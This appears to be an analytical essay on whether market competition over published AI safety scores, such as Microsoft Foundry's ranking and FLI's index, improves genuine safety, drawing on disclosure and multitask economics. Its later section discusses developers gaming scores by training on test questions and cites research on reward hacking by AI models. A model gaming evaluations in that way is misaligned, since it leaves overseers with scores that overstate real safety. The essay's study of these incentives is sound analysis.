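# Does Market Competition on Disclosed AI Safety Scores Produce a Race to the Top?

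## What safety scores are and what a race to the top requires

A company that wants to build a product on an AI model can pick the model from an online catalogue, and some catalogues now show a safety rank beside quality and price. On Foundry, the cloud platform where Microsoft offers AI models, customers can sort models by quality, safety, estimated cost or speed, plot quality against safety on a chart, and compare up to three models side by side. In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, which announced the safety ranking for Microsoft, Liu (2025) suggested using the chart to find either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best performer that meets a chosen safety threshold. Microsoft has not benchmarked every model it lists.

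If enough buyers shop like this, developers have a commercial reason to make their models safer, and an improvement by one puts pressure on the others. Supporters call this a race to the top. Whether it happens depends partly on AI itself, but economists have studied much the same question for decades in markets such as restaurants, hospitals and cars.

### Kinds of score and routes to the public

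A safety score is a published grade, rank or number meant to show outsiders how safe an AI model or its developer's practices are. Genuine safety is how little harm a system causes or risks in actual use, whether or not a score reflects it.

Microsoft's ranking scores models on their behaviour, measured by how often each one complies with a standard set of requests for harmful material. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies' practices instead. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine developers on 37 indicators, in areas ranging from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The highest overall grade was a C+.

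A high score of one kind does not guarantee a high score of the other. A developer can raise its company grade by publishing a whistleblower policy without changing how its model behaves, and it can train a model to refuse more of the test requests without changing its internal controls. The two kinds overlap a little, since the Institute's experts also look at benchmark results. Every score measures some aspects of safety, its scored dimensions, and leaves out others, its unscored dimensions. Microsoft warns that no single open benchmark can represent the full safety of a system. Gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve genuine safety, for example by training a model on the test's own questions.

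Disclosure also varies by who decides what is published. Under voluntary disclosure, the developer decides. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy of publishing its own assessment of the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Under platform-mandated disclosure, a marketplace, app store or cloud seller publishes scores for the products it carries, as Microsoft does with its ranking, or requires sellers to provide them. Governments can also require disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported that California had passed the first law requiring frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models, to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. Developers must publish their frameworks for managing these risks, but the law does not produce a grade, so someone else has to derive one from the documents.

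The Future of Life Institute's index fits none of these routes well. Its experts grade a company from public material whether or not the company cooperates, and the company chooses only whether to answer a survey. Dranove and Jin's (2010) review of the economic research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treats such private third-party ratings as a separate class, with the *U.S. News* college rankings as an example. It counts a seller's own statements as disclosure only if someone else can verify them, which rules out an advertisement that simply calls a model safe. A certifier is a third party that tests or audits a product and reports the result. Where several certifiers compete, a developer can seek several ratings and publish only the most favourable, a practice called rating shopping.

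### The phrase "race to the top"

Anthropic did the most to bring the phrase into AI policy. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic hoped that wide adoption of the policy would direct competitive incentives toward solving safety problems. The introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, by Anthropic's chief executive, expressed the hope that governments as well as companies would build on each other's frameworks. The list of company values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* puts more weight on customers. Its stated aim is a dynamic in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and Anthropic adds that "the market agrees" that building such systems is important.

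The phrase therefore covers two mechanisms that are easily confused. A developer may copy a rival's safety policy because its staff, its peers or legislators expect it to, with no customer involved, or it may build a safer product because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. When Anthropic reviewed its record in February 2026, most of the successes it listed involved the first mechanism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its rivals, had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and the principles behind these frameworks had helped to inform early AI laws. These successes show that Anthropic had influence, but they are weak evidence on whether a customer such as a hospital group buys the safer model.

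The Future of Life Institute also wants a race to the top, and tries to start one from outside the industry. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, argued for one when the Institute released its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which advises each company on how to raise its next score "with relatively modest effort". But Tegmark does not think grades are enough. In the Institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), he said that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for legally binding standards.

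### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

The economic case for publishing scores starts from what happens when buyers can't tell safe models from risky ones. Suppose a buyer values a safe model at $100 a month per user and a risky one at $40, and that developers need $75 and $25 respectively to cover their costs. If buyers can tell the two apart, both kinds sell, the safe model for between $75 and $100 and the risky one for between $25 and $40.

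If half the models on offer are risky and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $70. That is less than $75, so the developers of safe models withdraw. Buyers work out that only risky models remain, and the price drops to $40 or below. The dollar figures are invented, but the example has the same structure as the one in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explained George Akerlof's work when he shared that year's economics prize.

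*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which buyers can't observe the quality of individual cars. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars they value at p or less, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average at three quarters of p and refuse to pay p. This happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides.

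For AI safety, the damage to incentives probably matters more than the collapse of trade. In the dollar example, if only three models in ten are risky, the average value is $82 and the developers of safe models stay in the market. If the developer of one risky model spends the extra $50 per user to make it safe, the average rises to $88. That developer earns only $6 more per user, and its nine rivals each earn the same $6 without spending anything. Akerlof made the general point that the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers, and only slightly to the seller who provides it. If every model has a credible score, a risky model fetches up to $40 and a safe one up to $100, so the same $50 can bring in an extra $60.

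Buyers of AI are often in the position of Akerlof's car buyers. The hospital group can judge in an afternoon whether a chatbot writes clearly, but a trial won't show whether it will give dangerous advice once in fifty thousand conversations, and the group may not find out afterwards either. Dranove and Jin observe that a hospital patient who fares badly may likewise never learn whether the staff were at fault. They note that demand for outside ratings tends to be strongest for goods of this type.

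The analogy is loose because Akerlof's seller knows the quality of the car, while an AI developer may not know how safe its model is. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that some of its models had come close to its danger thresholds and that it could not determine from its tests whether they had crossed them. When the developer doesn't know either, making it disclose what it does know closes only part of the information gap, and someone has to develop better tests to close the rest.

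Disclosure may not need to be mandatory. Developers of safe models gain by revealing their scores, and in theory this leads every seller but the worst to disclose, because buyers assume that silence hides bad news. Dranove and Jin report that this process, called unraveling, often fails to occur in practice.

### Four conditions

For competition on a published score to make AI systems safer, four conditions have to hold together:

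1. The score tracks genuine safety.
2. Buyers see the score and understand it.
3. Their purchases respond to it.
4. Improving safety is the developer's cheapest way to raise the score.

Each of these requirements can fail in the hospital group's case. The top-ranked model may do well on single requests but badly in the long, anxious conversations that patients have. The staff who choose the model may never open the safety chart, or may mistake a two-point gap that is just noise for a large difference. They may understand the score and still buy on price. The developer may also find that teaching the model to recognise the test costs less than making it safe.

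The score must track genuine safety, and improving safety must be the cheapest way to raise the score. These two requirements can fail at different times. A score may be an excellent guide to safety when a certifier introduces it, before any developer has worked on raising it, and a poor one two years later. The way buyers respond to scores also matters. Buyers who look for the safest model at a given quality reward every improvement, while those who only want a model above a fixed bar give developers no reason to exceed it.

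Even buyers who read the scores correctly can fail to choose safer models, because much of the harm from AI is external, meaning that it falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Microsoft's tests, for example, include requests for help with cybercrime and with chemical and biological weapons, and the company that bought the model will seldom be the victim of such crimes. Suppose a safer model costs the hospital group $20,000 more a year, but saves the group $5,000 in expected losses and saves strangers $100,000. Switching would produce a net gain of $85,000 overall, but the group would lose $15,000, so it will decline if it considers only its own finances.

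Better information solves the lemons problem but not the problem of harm to strangers. Liability law can shift some of the strangers' loss onto the buyer, and some buyers will pay extra out of conscience. Otherwise, scores will probably affect purchases more when they measure harms that come back to the customer, such as bad advice to the hospital's own patients, than when they measure the catastrophic risks that most worry the Future of Life Institute.

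### The case that competition rewards speed

External harm is also central to the opposing view, which holds that competition among AI developers pushes safety down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. More speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first. When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off on balance. They do so, Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, because a firm that drops out suffers the catastrophe anyway,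 so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) isolates this shared danger as a "hazard externality" and estimates how much it adds to the incentive to race.

Some behavioural evidence supports the same view. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. These were people playing a stylised game, so the result is at most suggestive about companies.

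Much of the disagreement is about what earns a developer money. In the race model, the prize goes to whoever finishes first, while in the market Anthropic describes, customers pay for reliability along the way. Both could be right about different harms, since a developer might fix the failures its customers notice and neglect the dangers they don't. The race model also allows a modest race to the top, because a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. Credible disclosure might be one way to show that commitment.

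*Don't rely on a race to the top* takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that competition leads to some safety improvements, but argues that competition will not get every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. The essay concludes that competition should be combined with rules that raise "the floor".

### How researchers isolate the effect of a score

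Studies of real markets have to separate the effect of a score from everything else that changed at the time, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a city starts posting hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fall from 20 to 14 per 100,000 residents. A cool summer or better refrigeration might explain part of that drop of 6. Researchers therefore look at a similar city without grades, where admissions fell from 22 to 19 over the same period. They subtract that drop of 3 from the first city's drop of 6 and attribute the remaining 3 to the grades. The cities can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the grades their admissions would have fallen by the same amount. If the first city also hired more inspectors that year, the estimate combines the effects of both policies. For AI, it is also hard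 to find a market that the scores did not affect, because developers sell the same models almost everywhere at once.

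## Theory: when developers disclose their scores voluntarily

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently developed the theory of unraveling in 1981. They showed that, under certain assumptions, every seller except the worst will disclose its quality even if no law requires it.

### How silence unravels

Suppose three developers' models score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it for free. Buyers know the three scores but not which model has which, and they will pay $1 per user for each point they expect a model to have.

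If all three developers stay silent, buyers expect the average score and pay $60 for each model. The developer that scored 90 can publish its score and charge $90 instead. Buyers then know that the two silent models score 60 and 30, so they pay only $45 for either. The developer that scored 60 now gains $15 by publishing. Buyers then know that the last silent developer scored 30, so it earns $30 whether it publishes or not.

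The same thing happens with any number of sellers. Buyers pay each seller in a silent group according to the group's average score. If the scores differ, the best seller is worth more than that average and gains by disclosing its score, so the group cannot last. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, built his proof on the point that a seller who can always reveal its exact quality never has to accept less than that quality is worth.

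Grossman illustrated the result with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says the box contains at least six, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty. By the same reasoning, a developer that announces only that its model scored at least 70 will get the price of a model that scored exactly 70.

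The seller in Grossman's model has no competitors and never expects to see the buyer again. Grossman chose this case because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people, yet the seller still reveals everything. Disclosure therefore comes from buyers' suspicion and doesn't require competition. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

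Industries often behave as if they care a great deal about disclosure laws, even though unraveling would make those laws redundant and give only the worst sellers a reason to care. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, point out that lobbying by American car dealers in 1976 ended federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars, and that hospitals opposed a 2000 proposal to make them report serious medical errors. Some of the assumptions behind unraveling presumably fail in these markets.

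### What buyers have to know

The prediction that developers will disclose their scores voluntarily depends mainly on four assumptions: buyers can verify a published score, publishing costs nothing, buyers know that the developer has a score to publish, and buyers agree on which scores are better.

Verification matters because any seller can make a claim that buyers can't check. In Grossman's example, a patient can check which medical school a doctor attended, but not the doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Every doctor could make that claim, so it doesn't help patients tell good doctors from bad ones, which is the problem in Akerlof's market for lemons.

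Grossman found that warranties partly solve this problem. Suppose a failure costs the buyer $1,000 and happens to 1% of the customers of a safe model and 10% of the customers of a risky one. A promise to cover the loss costs the safe developer $10 per customer on average and the risky developer $100. Buyers become suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover, so all sellers offer it, and a buyer with full cover no longer needs to know which model is safer. This works only if both sides can observe the failure afterwards, which is often hard with AI. The warranty would also have to cover people other than the buyer to deal with harm to them. Grossman noted that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold him a burglar alarm, and he was surprised that warranties weren't more common.

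Milgrom's version also needs buyers to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He worked out what happens when buyers have time for only some of the results, too. If a developer has run 20 comparable tests and a buyer will read five, the developer publishes its best five. The buyer correctly assumes that the other 15 results are no better than the worst of the five, but can't tell how much worse they are.

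Dranove and Jin list several further assumptions, including that buyers already know how quality varies across the market. If they don't, a good seller's disclosure can frighten them away from the whole product. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A developer whose model gives dangerous advice half as often as its rivals' may face a similar problem if most customers had assumed that no model ever gave any. A seller with a good result today may also withhold it because it expects to have to publish next year's, which may be worse.

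### How much stays hidden

Simple algebra shows how far unraveling goes when only one assumption fails. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that the price in dollars equals the score buyers expect. In each case, a seller with a threshold score, t, earns the same whether or not it publishes, and only sellers with scores above t publish.

Start with the cost of disclosure. A developer may have to pay an outside auditor, or pay staff to remove sensitive details from a report. Call the cost c per user. If everyone below t is silent, silent scores run evenly from 0 to t and buyers pay t/2 for a silent model. A seller exactly at t earns t − c by publishing, so

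t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If publishing a score costs $10, sellers hide scores below 20, and models with hidden scores sell for $10. A seller with a score of 18 would keep only $8 after publishing, so it stays silent, while a seller with a score of 25 would keep $15 and publishes. The cutoff also depends on the developer's size, because a $1 million audit costs $10 per user for a developer with 100,000 users but only $1 per user for one with a million. If buyers know each developer's size, the smaller developer hides scores below 20 and the larger one hides only those below 2.

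This kind of silence isn't necessarily a problem. In the example with a $10 cost, 80% of sellers disclose, so disclosure costs an average of $8 across all sellers. That money is wasted, because the models don't change and the average buyer is no better off. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets with costly disclosure produce too much of it, and that a government should subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that this result seems to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that sellers can't misrepresent quality. The example also leaves out any harm to third parties and any improvement that disclosure might encourage.

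In the next case, buyers don't know whether a seller has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price. They can withhold bad news undetected because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding it from one who has no news.

Suppose that half of all developers have no test result and can't prove it. Their models score 50 on average. Of the other half, a fraction t/100 have scores below t and hide them, and these average t/2. Buyers pay the average over everyone who is silent, and the seller at the threshold must be indifferent between that price and t:

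(½ × 50 + ½ × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × t/100) = t.

Multiplying out gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is t = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. A developer that scored 35 can therefore pass as one that never ran the test, and charge $41. If the untested share is u instead of one half, the same steps give t = 100√u/(1 + √u).

Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms withhold less information when investors are more likely to know whether the firms have it. For AI, this suggests that a public register of the tests each developer has run would expose some bad results, even if the register didn't include results.

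In the last case disclosure is free and every seller has a score, but some buyers don't think about what silence means. A share n of them treat a silent model as average, worth $50. The rest correctly expect t/2. If the price reflects the mix of the two, the threshold satisfies

50n + (1 − n)t/2 = t, which gives t = 100n/(1 + n).

If a quarter of buyers are naive in this way, scores below 20 stay hidden. Even if all of them are, sellers with scores above 50 still disclose, because an average price is too low for them. In *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience*, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004) built a fuller model in which people have limited attention. The more people overlook failures to disclose, the less sellers disclose, and people end up too optimistic. In their model, requiring disclosure can also make people's beliefs less accurate. How many real buyers overlook a missing score is a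 question for experiments.

The table gives the score below which sellers stay silent in each case.

| Size of the problem | Disclosure costs this many dollars per user | This percentage of sellers have no result | This percentage of buyers take silence as average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| 25 | 50 | 33 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 41 | 33 |

Even a few untested developers make it much easier for others to hide low scores. If one developer in ten has no result, the others can hide any score below 24. If instead one buyer in ten is naive, they can hide only scores below 9. When an AI developer is silent, much of the doubt is about whether it has a result at all, because outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run.

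A $10 disclosure cost and a market in which a quarter of buyers are naive produce the same disclosure threshold, 20, but justify different policies. Levin, Peck and Ye (2005) explain in *Quality Disclosure and Competition* that money spent on disclosure is a real cost to society, while a seller who reveals a low score to naive buyers only loses revenue. When some buyers are naive, sellers therefore disclose too little, which is a case for requiring disclosure. A simpler remedy may sometimes be enough, such as a cloud platform printing "developer declined to publish" where buyers would otherwise overlook a blank space.

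### Why competition can reduce disclosure

Levin and colleagues found that a monopolist discloses more than companies with rivals do, even though those companies have customers to win. They compared two rival firms that sell one product each with a single firm that sells both. The products differ in quality and in a matter of taste, such as flavour, and disclosing the quality of each product costs a fixed amount.

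Suppose this cost is a tenth of what each rival would earn if neither disclosed. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, Levin and colleagues' formulas imply that each rival discloses its quality only if it is about 33 or higher. The single firm discloses the quality of its better product if it is about 20 or higher. For its weaker product, the threshold is between about 21 and 32, depending on how good the better one is.

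The difference comes from pricing. When buyers' estimate of one competing firm's quality rises by a dollar's worth, that firm can raise its price by only 33 cents, because the rival cuts its price by 33 cents to keep customers. A single owner of both products has no reason to undercut itself, so it raises the price of the better product by 75 cents. It also raises the price of the other by 25 cents, because the people who still buy it are those who like its flavour most. A competing firm wins some extra customers by disclosing, but not enough to make up for the smaller price increase.

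This result compares two firms with one, so it doesn't show that ten AI developers would disclose less than five. Levin and colleagues also cite models in which more competition leads to more disclosure. One of these assumes that outsiders aren't sure whether a firm has any information, which fits AI better. The direction of the effect in AI markets is therefore uncertain, and it would be a mistake to assume that adding competitors will lead developers to disclose hidden scores.

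Levin and colleagues' model still assumes that all buyers value quality equally. Hotz and Xiao let buyers differ, and find that a seller may hide good quality even when disclosure is free and buyers are fully rational. They place two firms, A and B, at opposite ends of a street, which represents any difference in taste. Some buyers are satisfied with adequate quality. Others, the "quality-lovers", will pay for as much quality as they can get, and most of them live near B.

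To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that travelling the length of the street costs $10, and that high quality is worth $8 more than low quality to a quality-lover. The share of quality-lovers rises steadily from zero at A's end of the street to 100% at B's end. Firm B has high quality and has disclosed it. If A also has high quality and discloses it, the products differ only in location. Each firm charges $10 and serves half the street, so A earns $5 per resident.

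If A stays silent, buyers expect average quality from it, which quality-lovers value at $4 less than B's. B raises its price to $13.17 and earns most of its money from the quality-lovers at its end. A then faces less price competition, so it can charge $11.83 and still sell to 47% of residents, earning $5.60 per resident. Silence is also best for A if its quality is low, because revealing that would drive the quality-lovers away. Since A stays silent either way, buyers learn nothing from its silence and are right to expect average quality.

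The result depends on where the buyers who value quality are located. If they were spread evenly along the street, firm A would earn more by disclosing high quality. An AI market could resemble the uneven case if the most cautious customers, such as hospitals, already favoured one developer for reasons unrelated to safety. A rival with an equally good safety score might then withhold it to avoid a price war. In that case, a disclosure rule would help buyers by forcing the two firms to compete on price.

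### Compulsory disclosure and the incentive to test

A government or a platform can try to avoid these problems by making disclosure compulsory, but developers may respond by finding out less about their models' safety. The economists Matthews and Postlewaite showed this in 1985 for a seller who can choose whether to test its product, and Shavell studied the problem again in 1994. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results.

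The even spread of scores from 0 to 100 shows why. Suppose that a test costs $5 per user and that developers don't know their scores until they run it. If nobody tests under voluntary disclosure, every model sells for $50. A developer that secretly runs the test can publish a score above 50 and hide one below it. Half the time it publishes and earns $75 on average, and the rest of the time it stays silent and earns $50. Its average is $62.50, a gain of $12.50 for a $5 test, so it runs the test. As more developers do the same, their hidden bad results lower the price of models without published scores, which makes testing even more attractive to the rest. In the end everyone tests and almost everyone discloses.

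Now suppose that the law requires developers to publish every result they have. Buyers then know that a silent developer hasn't tested and isn't hiding a bad result, so they pay it $50. A developer that tests must publish the result whether it is good or bad, so it earns $50 on average, minus $5 for the test. No developer tests, so there are no results to publish.

In ordinary markets, a developer may also test because it needs the results to fix its product or defend itself in court, or because regulators require the test. But a rule that requires AI developers to publish every dangerous-capability evaluation they run, but lets them choose which ones to run, would still give them a reason to run fewer. The loss would be greater than in the example, where testing doesn't change the product, because developers would be less likely to find and fix faults.

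Grossman worried that if broad disclosure laws let buyers sue over anything a seller left out, sellers would disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant. Buyers would then struggle to find the facts that matter, and disclosure might stop revealing quality. He thought specific, cheaply verified facts needed no disclosure law, but he urged "extreme caution" about drawing policy conclusions from his theory, since its result fails when disclosure is costly.

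### When rivals read the warning

Both customers and competitors read safety disclosures. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it started a project to help defenders fix them. The announcement also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such vulnerabilities. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses the episode to introduce a theoretical model of how safety disclosures can speed up rivals, though he notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

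In Ding's model, a laboratory may find verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can take precautions, but a rival sees the warning too. Although the warning contains no performance figures, advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the rival infers that the laboratory may be ahead. The rival may then start its own next training run sooner, which raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both.

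Ding works through an example in which 70% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced. The rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is ahead. A warning from a randomly chosen laboratory would meet that threshold. But being chased harms an advanced laboratory three times as much as it harms the others, so only 18% of advanced laboratories publish their evidence, compared with 28% of the others. This lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to exactly 60%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it sped up after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would publish that it would no longer gain from doing so.

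So the laboratories most likely to hide a danger are those with the most valuable research leads, unlike in the earlier cases, where the sellers with the worst scores hid them. Outsiders can't infer from a laboratory's silence that it is hiding a danger, because most silent laboratories have found none.

The effect on safety depends on why laboratories publish. Ding proves that voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall if laboratories publish only to reduce the risk of a shared accident. Such a laboratory publishes only when the precautions are worth more to it than the extra danger from the chase. This guarantee no longer holds when laboratories also receive outside rewards for publishing. In the example, warnings lower the probability of an accident by 0.020 percentage points with no reward and by 0.039 points with the optimal reward. With a reward more than three times that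 size, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the probability rises by 0.077 points.

Ding counts publicity among these outside rewards, and extra sales would presumably work the same way. A race to the top depends on this kind of reward. In his model, a modest reward leads laboratories to disclose warnings they would otherwise withhold, but a large one increases the danger.

In the example, accident risk falls much further when Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings. At a reward level where public warnings alone reduce the risk by 0.024 points, adding the channel increases the reduction to 0.159 points. The rival also speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, instead of 61%. Outsiders don't lose information, because the share of advanced laboratories that publish their evidence rises from 18% to 21%. Another 10% report it in confidence.

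These figures illustrate the mechanism, but Ding chose the inputs rather than estimating them from data. The argument applies most clearly to reports of dangerous capabilities, because a high score for refusing harmful requests probably gives competitors little reason to think that a developer's research is ahead.

### Disclosure of a fixed quality

Grossman, Milgrom, Levin and colleagues, and Hotz and Xiao all take quality as given when the seller decides what to reveal, so their models can explain who discloses but can't show that disclosure improves products. In the example with three developers, unraveling moves $30 per user from the developer of the worst model to the developer of the best, but the scores stay at 90, 60 and 30.

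Disclosure changes how much a developer gains from improving its safety score. When publishing is free, each extra point raises the developer's price by $1. Whether it makes the improvement depends on what the point costs to achieve, which the theory of unraveling leaves out. When publishing costs $10 per user, the developer earns nothing from making its model safer until its score passes 20. If it raises its score from 5 to 15, for example, it stays silent and charges $10 at both scores.

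## Theory: when competition on a score improves safety itself

In the simplest model of a race to the top, safety has one dimension and the score measures it perfectly. Suppose that m units of safety cost a developer m²/2, so each unit costs more than the last, and that each unit earns the developer p in extra profit because buyers prefer safer models. The developer adds safety until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at m = p. If a new ranking raises p by 50%, safety rises by 50%.

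Real scores cover only part of safety, and the developer decides how to divide its effort between that part and the rest. Economists first worked out this problem for wages. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, and that a fixed salary can work better than any bonus based on test scores.

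### Scored and unscored safety work

Suppose that an AI developer puts effort m into the scored dimension of safety, such as refusing the harmful requests on a published test. It puts effort u into an unscored dimension, such as how its model behaves in long conversations with anxious patients. The total cost is

m²/2 + u²/2 + θmu,

where θ lies between −1 and 1 and describes how each kind of work affects the cost of the other. It is positive when more of one makes the other more expensive, for example because both need the same few engineers.

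Each unit of scored safety earns the developer p_m, and each unit of unscored safety earns p_u. Unscored safety usually earns something even though buyers can't compare it, because some customers leave after a bad experience, courts may award damages, and the developer's staff may care. The developer adds each kind of effort until the next unit costs what it earns:

m + θu = p_m

u + θm = p_u

The first equation gives m = p_m − θu. Putting this into the second gives u(1 − θ²) = p_u − θp_m, so

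u = (p_u − θp_m)/(1 − θ²)

and, by the same steps, m = (p_m − θp_u)/(1 − θ²).

When θ is positive, a larger reward for the score reduces unscored safety, even if the reward for unscored safety stays the same. If θ = 0.5 and both p_m and p_u are 2, the developer does 1.33 units of each kind of work. If a cloud platform then introduces a safety ranking, more customers shop by score, and p_m rises to 3, scored safety doubles to 2.67 and unscored safety halves to 0.67.

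| Reward for the score (p_m) | Scored safety (m) | Unscored safety (u) | Total if both matter equally | Total if unscored safety matters three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Each extra unit of scored safety reduces unscored safety by θ units, so the ranking makes the model less safe overall if a unit of unscored safety matters more than 1/θ times (here, twice) as much as a unit of scored safety. The published score doubles either way, so it can't show whether the model became safer.

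The ranking can displace unscored safety work only at conscientious developers that were already doing some. A developer with no reason to care about unscored safety has u = 0 from the start, so a larger reward for the score can only improve its model. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assumed that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus. Nursing homes offer a real-world test of whether this displacement happens, because their public ratings cover only part of their care.

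### When one kind of work helps the other

If θ is below zero, each kind of safety work makes the other easier. For example, a developer might build a system for recording and replaying its model's failures to do well on a published test, then use it to find failures the test doesn't cover. With θ = −0.5 and both rewards at 2, the developer does 4 units of each kind of work. If p_m, the reward for scored work, rises to 3, scored work rises to 5.33 units and unscored work to 4.67.

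For AI, θ probably differs between methods. Safety training that changes how a model treats harmful requests in general should help on both dimensions, while correcting its answers to one list of questions can take weeks and helps little elsewhere. A certifier can encourage developers to use general methods by choosing a varied test with secret questions over a fixed public list, which makes the narrow approach more attractive.

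### Gaming as a third use of effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Training a model on a test's questions is the AI equivalent.

Suppose the developer in the example with θ = 0.5 can also buy fake points for 2.5 each, up to a maximum score of 5. If a point earns 2, gaming loses money. If a point earns 3, the developer buys fake points until it reaches the maximum score, and does genuine work on the scored dimension only while that costs less than 2.5 a point. The formulas therefore apply with 2.5 in place of p_m, and give m = 2 and u = 1. As the reward for a point rises from 2 to 3, the published score rises from 1.33 to 5, but 3 of those 5 points are fake.

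If the reward rose from 3 to 10, the model would be no safer, because the developer could still get its last points by gaming the score for 2.5 each. The cost of gaming limits how much genuine safety a score can produce, however much buyers care about the score. Competition therefore improves safety only when doing so is the developer's cheapest way to raise the score. A certifier can raise the limit by making gaming more expensive, but a platform can't raise it by displaying the score more prominently.

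In this example, unscored safety also falls less with gaming, to 1 instead of 0.67, because the developer needs to move fewer engineers to scored work. This benefit shrinks or disappears if gaming takes up the same engineers' time.

Developers face a version of the same problem when they train a model, because training rewards only what they can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to this problem, with the AI model in the worker's place. It argues that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developer wanted, is unavoidable whenever the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the developer's goal.

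The paper also argues that the share of behaviour that tests cover falls toward zero as models gain more tools, such as browsers and databases. It assumes that the number of aspects of quality grows with the number of tool combinations, while testing effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, for example, and 100 form 4,950. The conclusion may not hold if most combinations fail for the same few reasons, because a modest set of tests could then cover them.

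### How large the reward should be

Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the best bonus for a measured task when the employer can't measure the other task at all. If a unit of unscored safety is worth w units of scored safety, the best bonus in the AI example is proportional to 1 − θw under their formula. With θ = 0.5 and w = 3, this is −0.5, so the ideal policy would pay the developer to score worse. But a developer could easily fail a test on purpose to collect the money, so the best practical bonus is zero, even if the test measures scored safety perfectly.

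They used similar reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder in a hurry would neglect both. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often reward finishing on time.

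An employer can withdraw a bonus that does harm, but nobody directly sets the reward for a high score in a market for AI models, because it comes from the choices of many buyers. The platform has some influence, since it decides how prominently to show the ranking, though rival platforms and journalists can publish the same scores.

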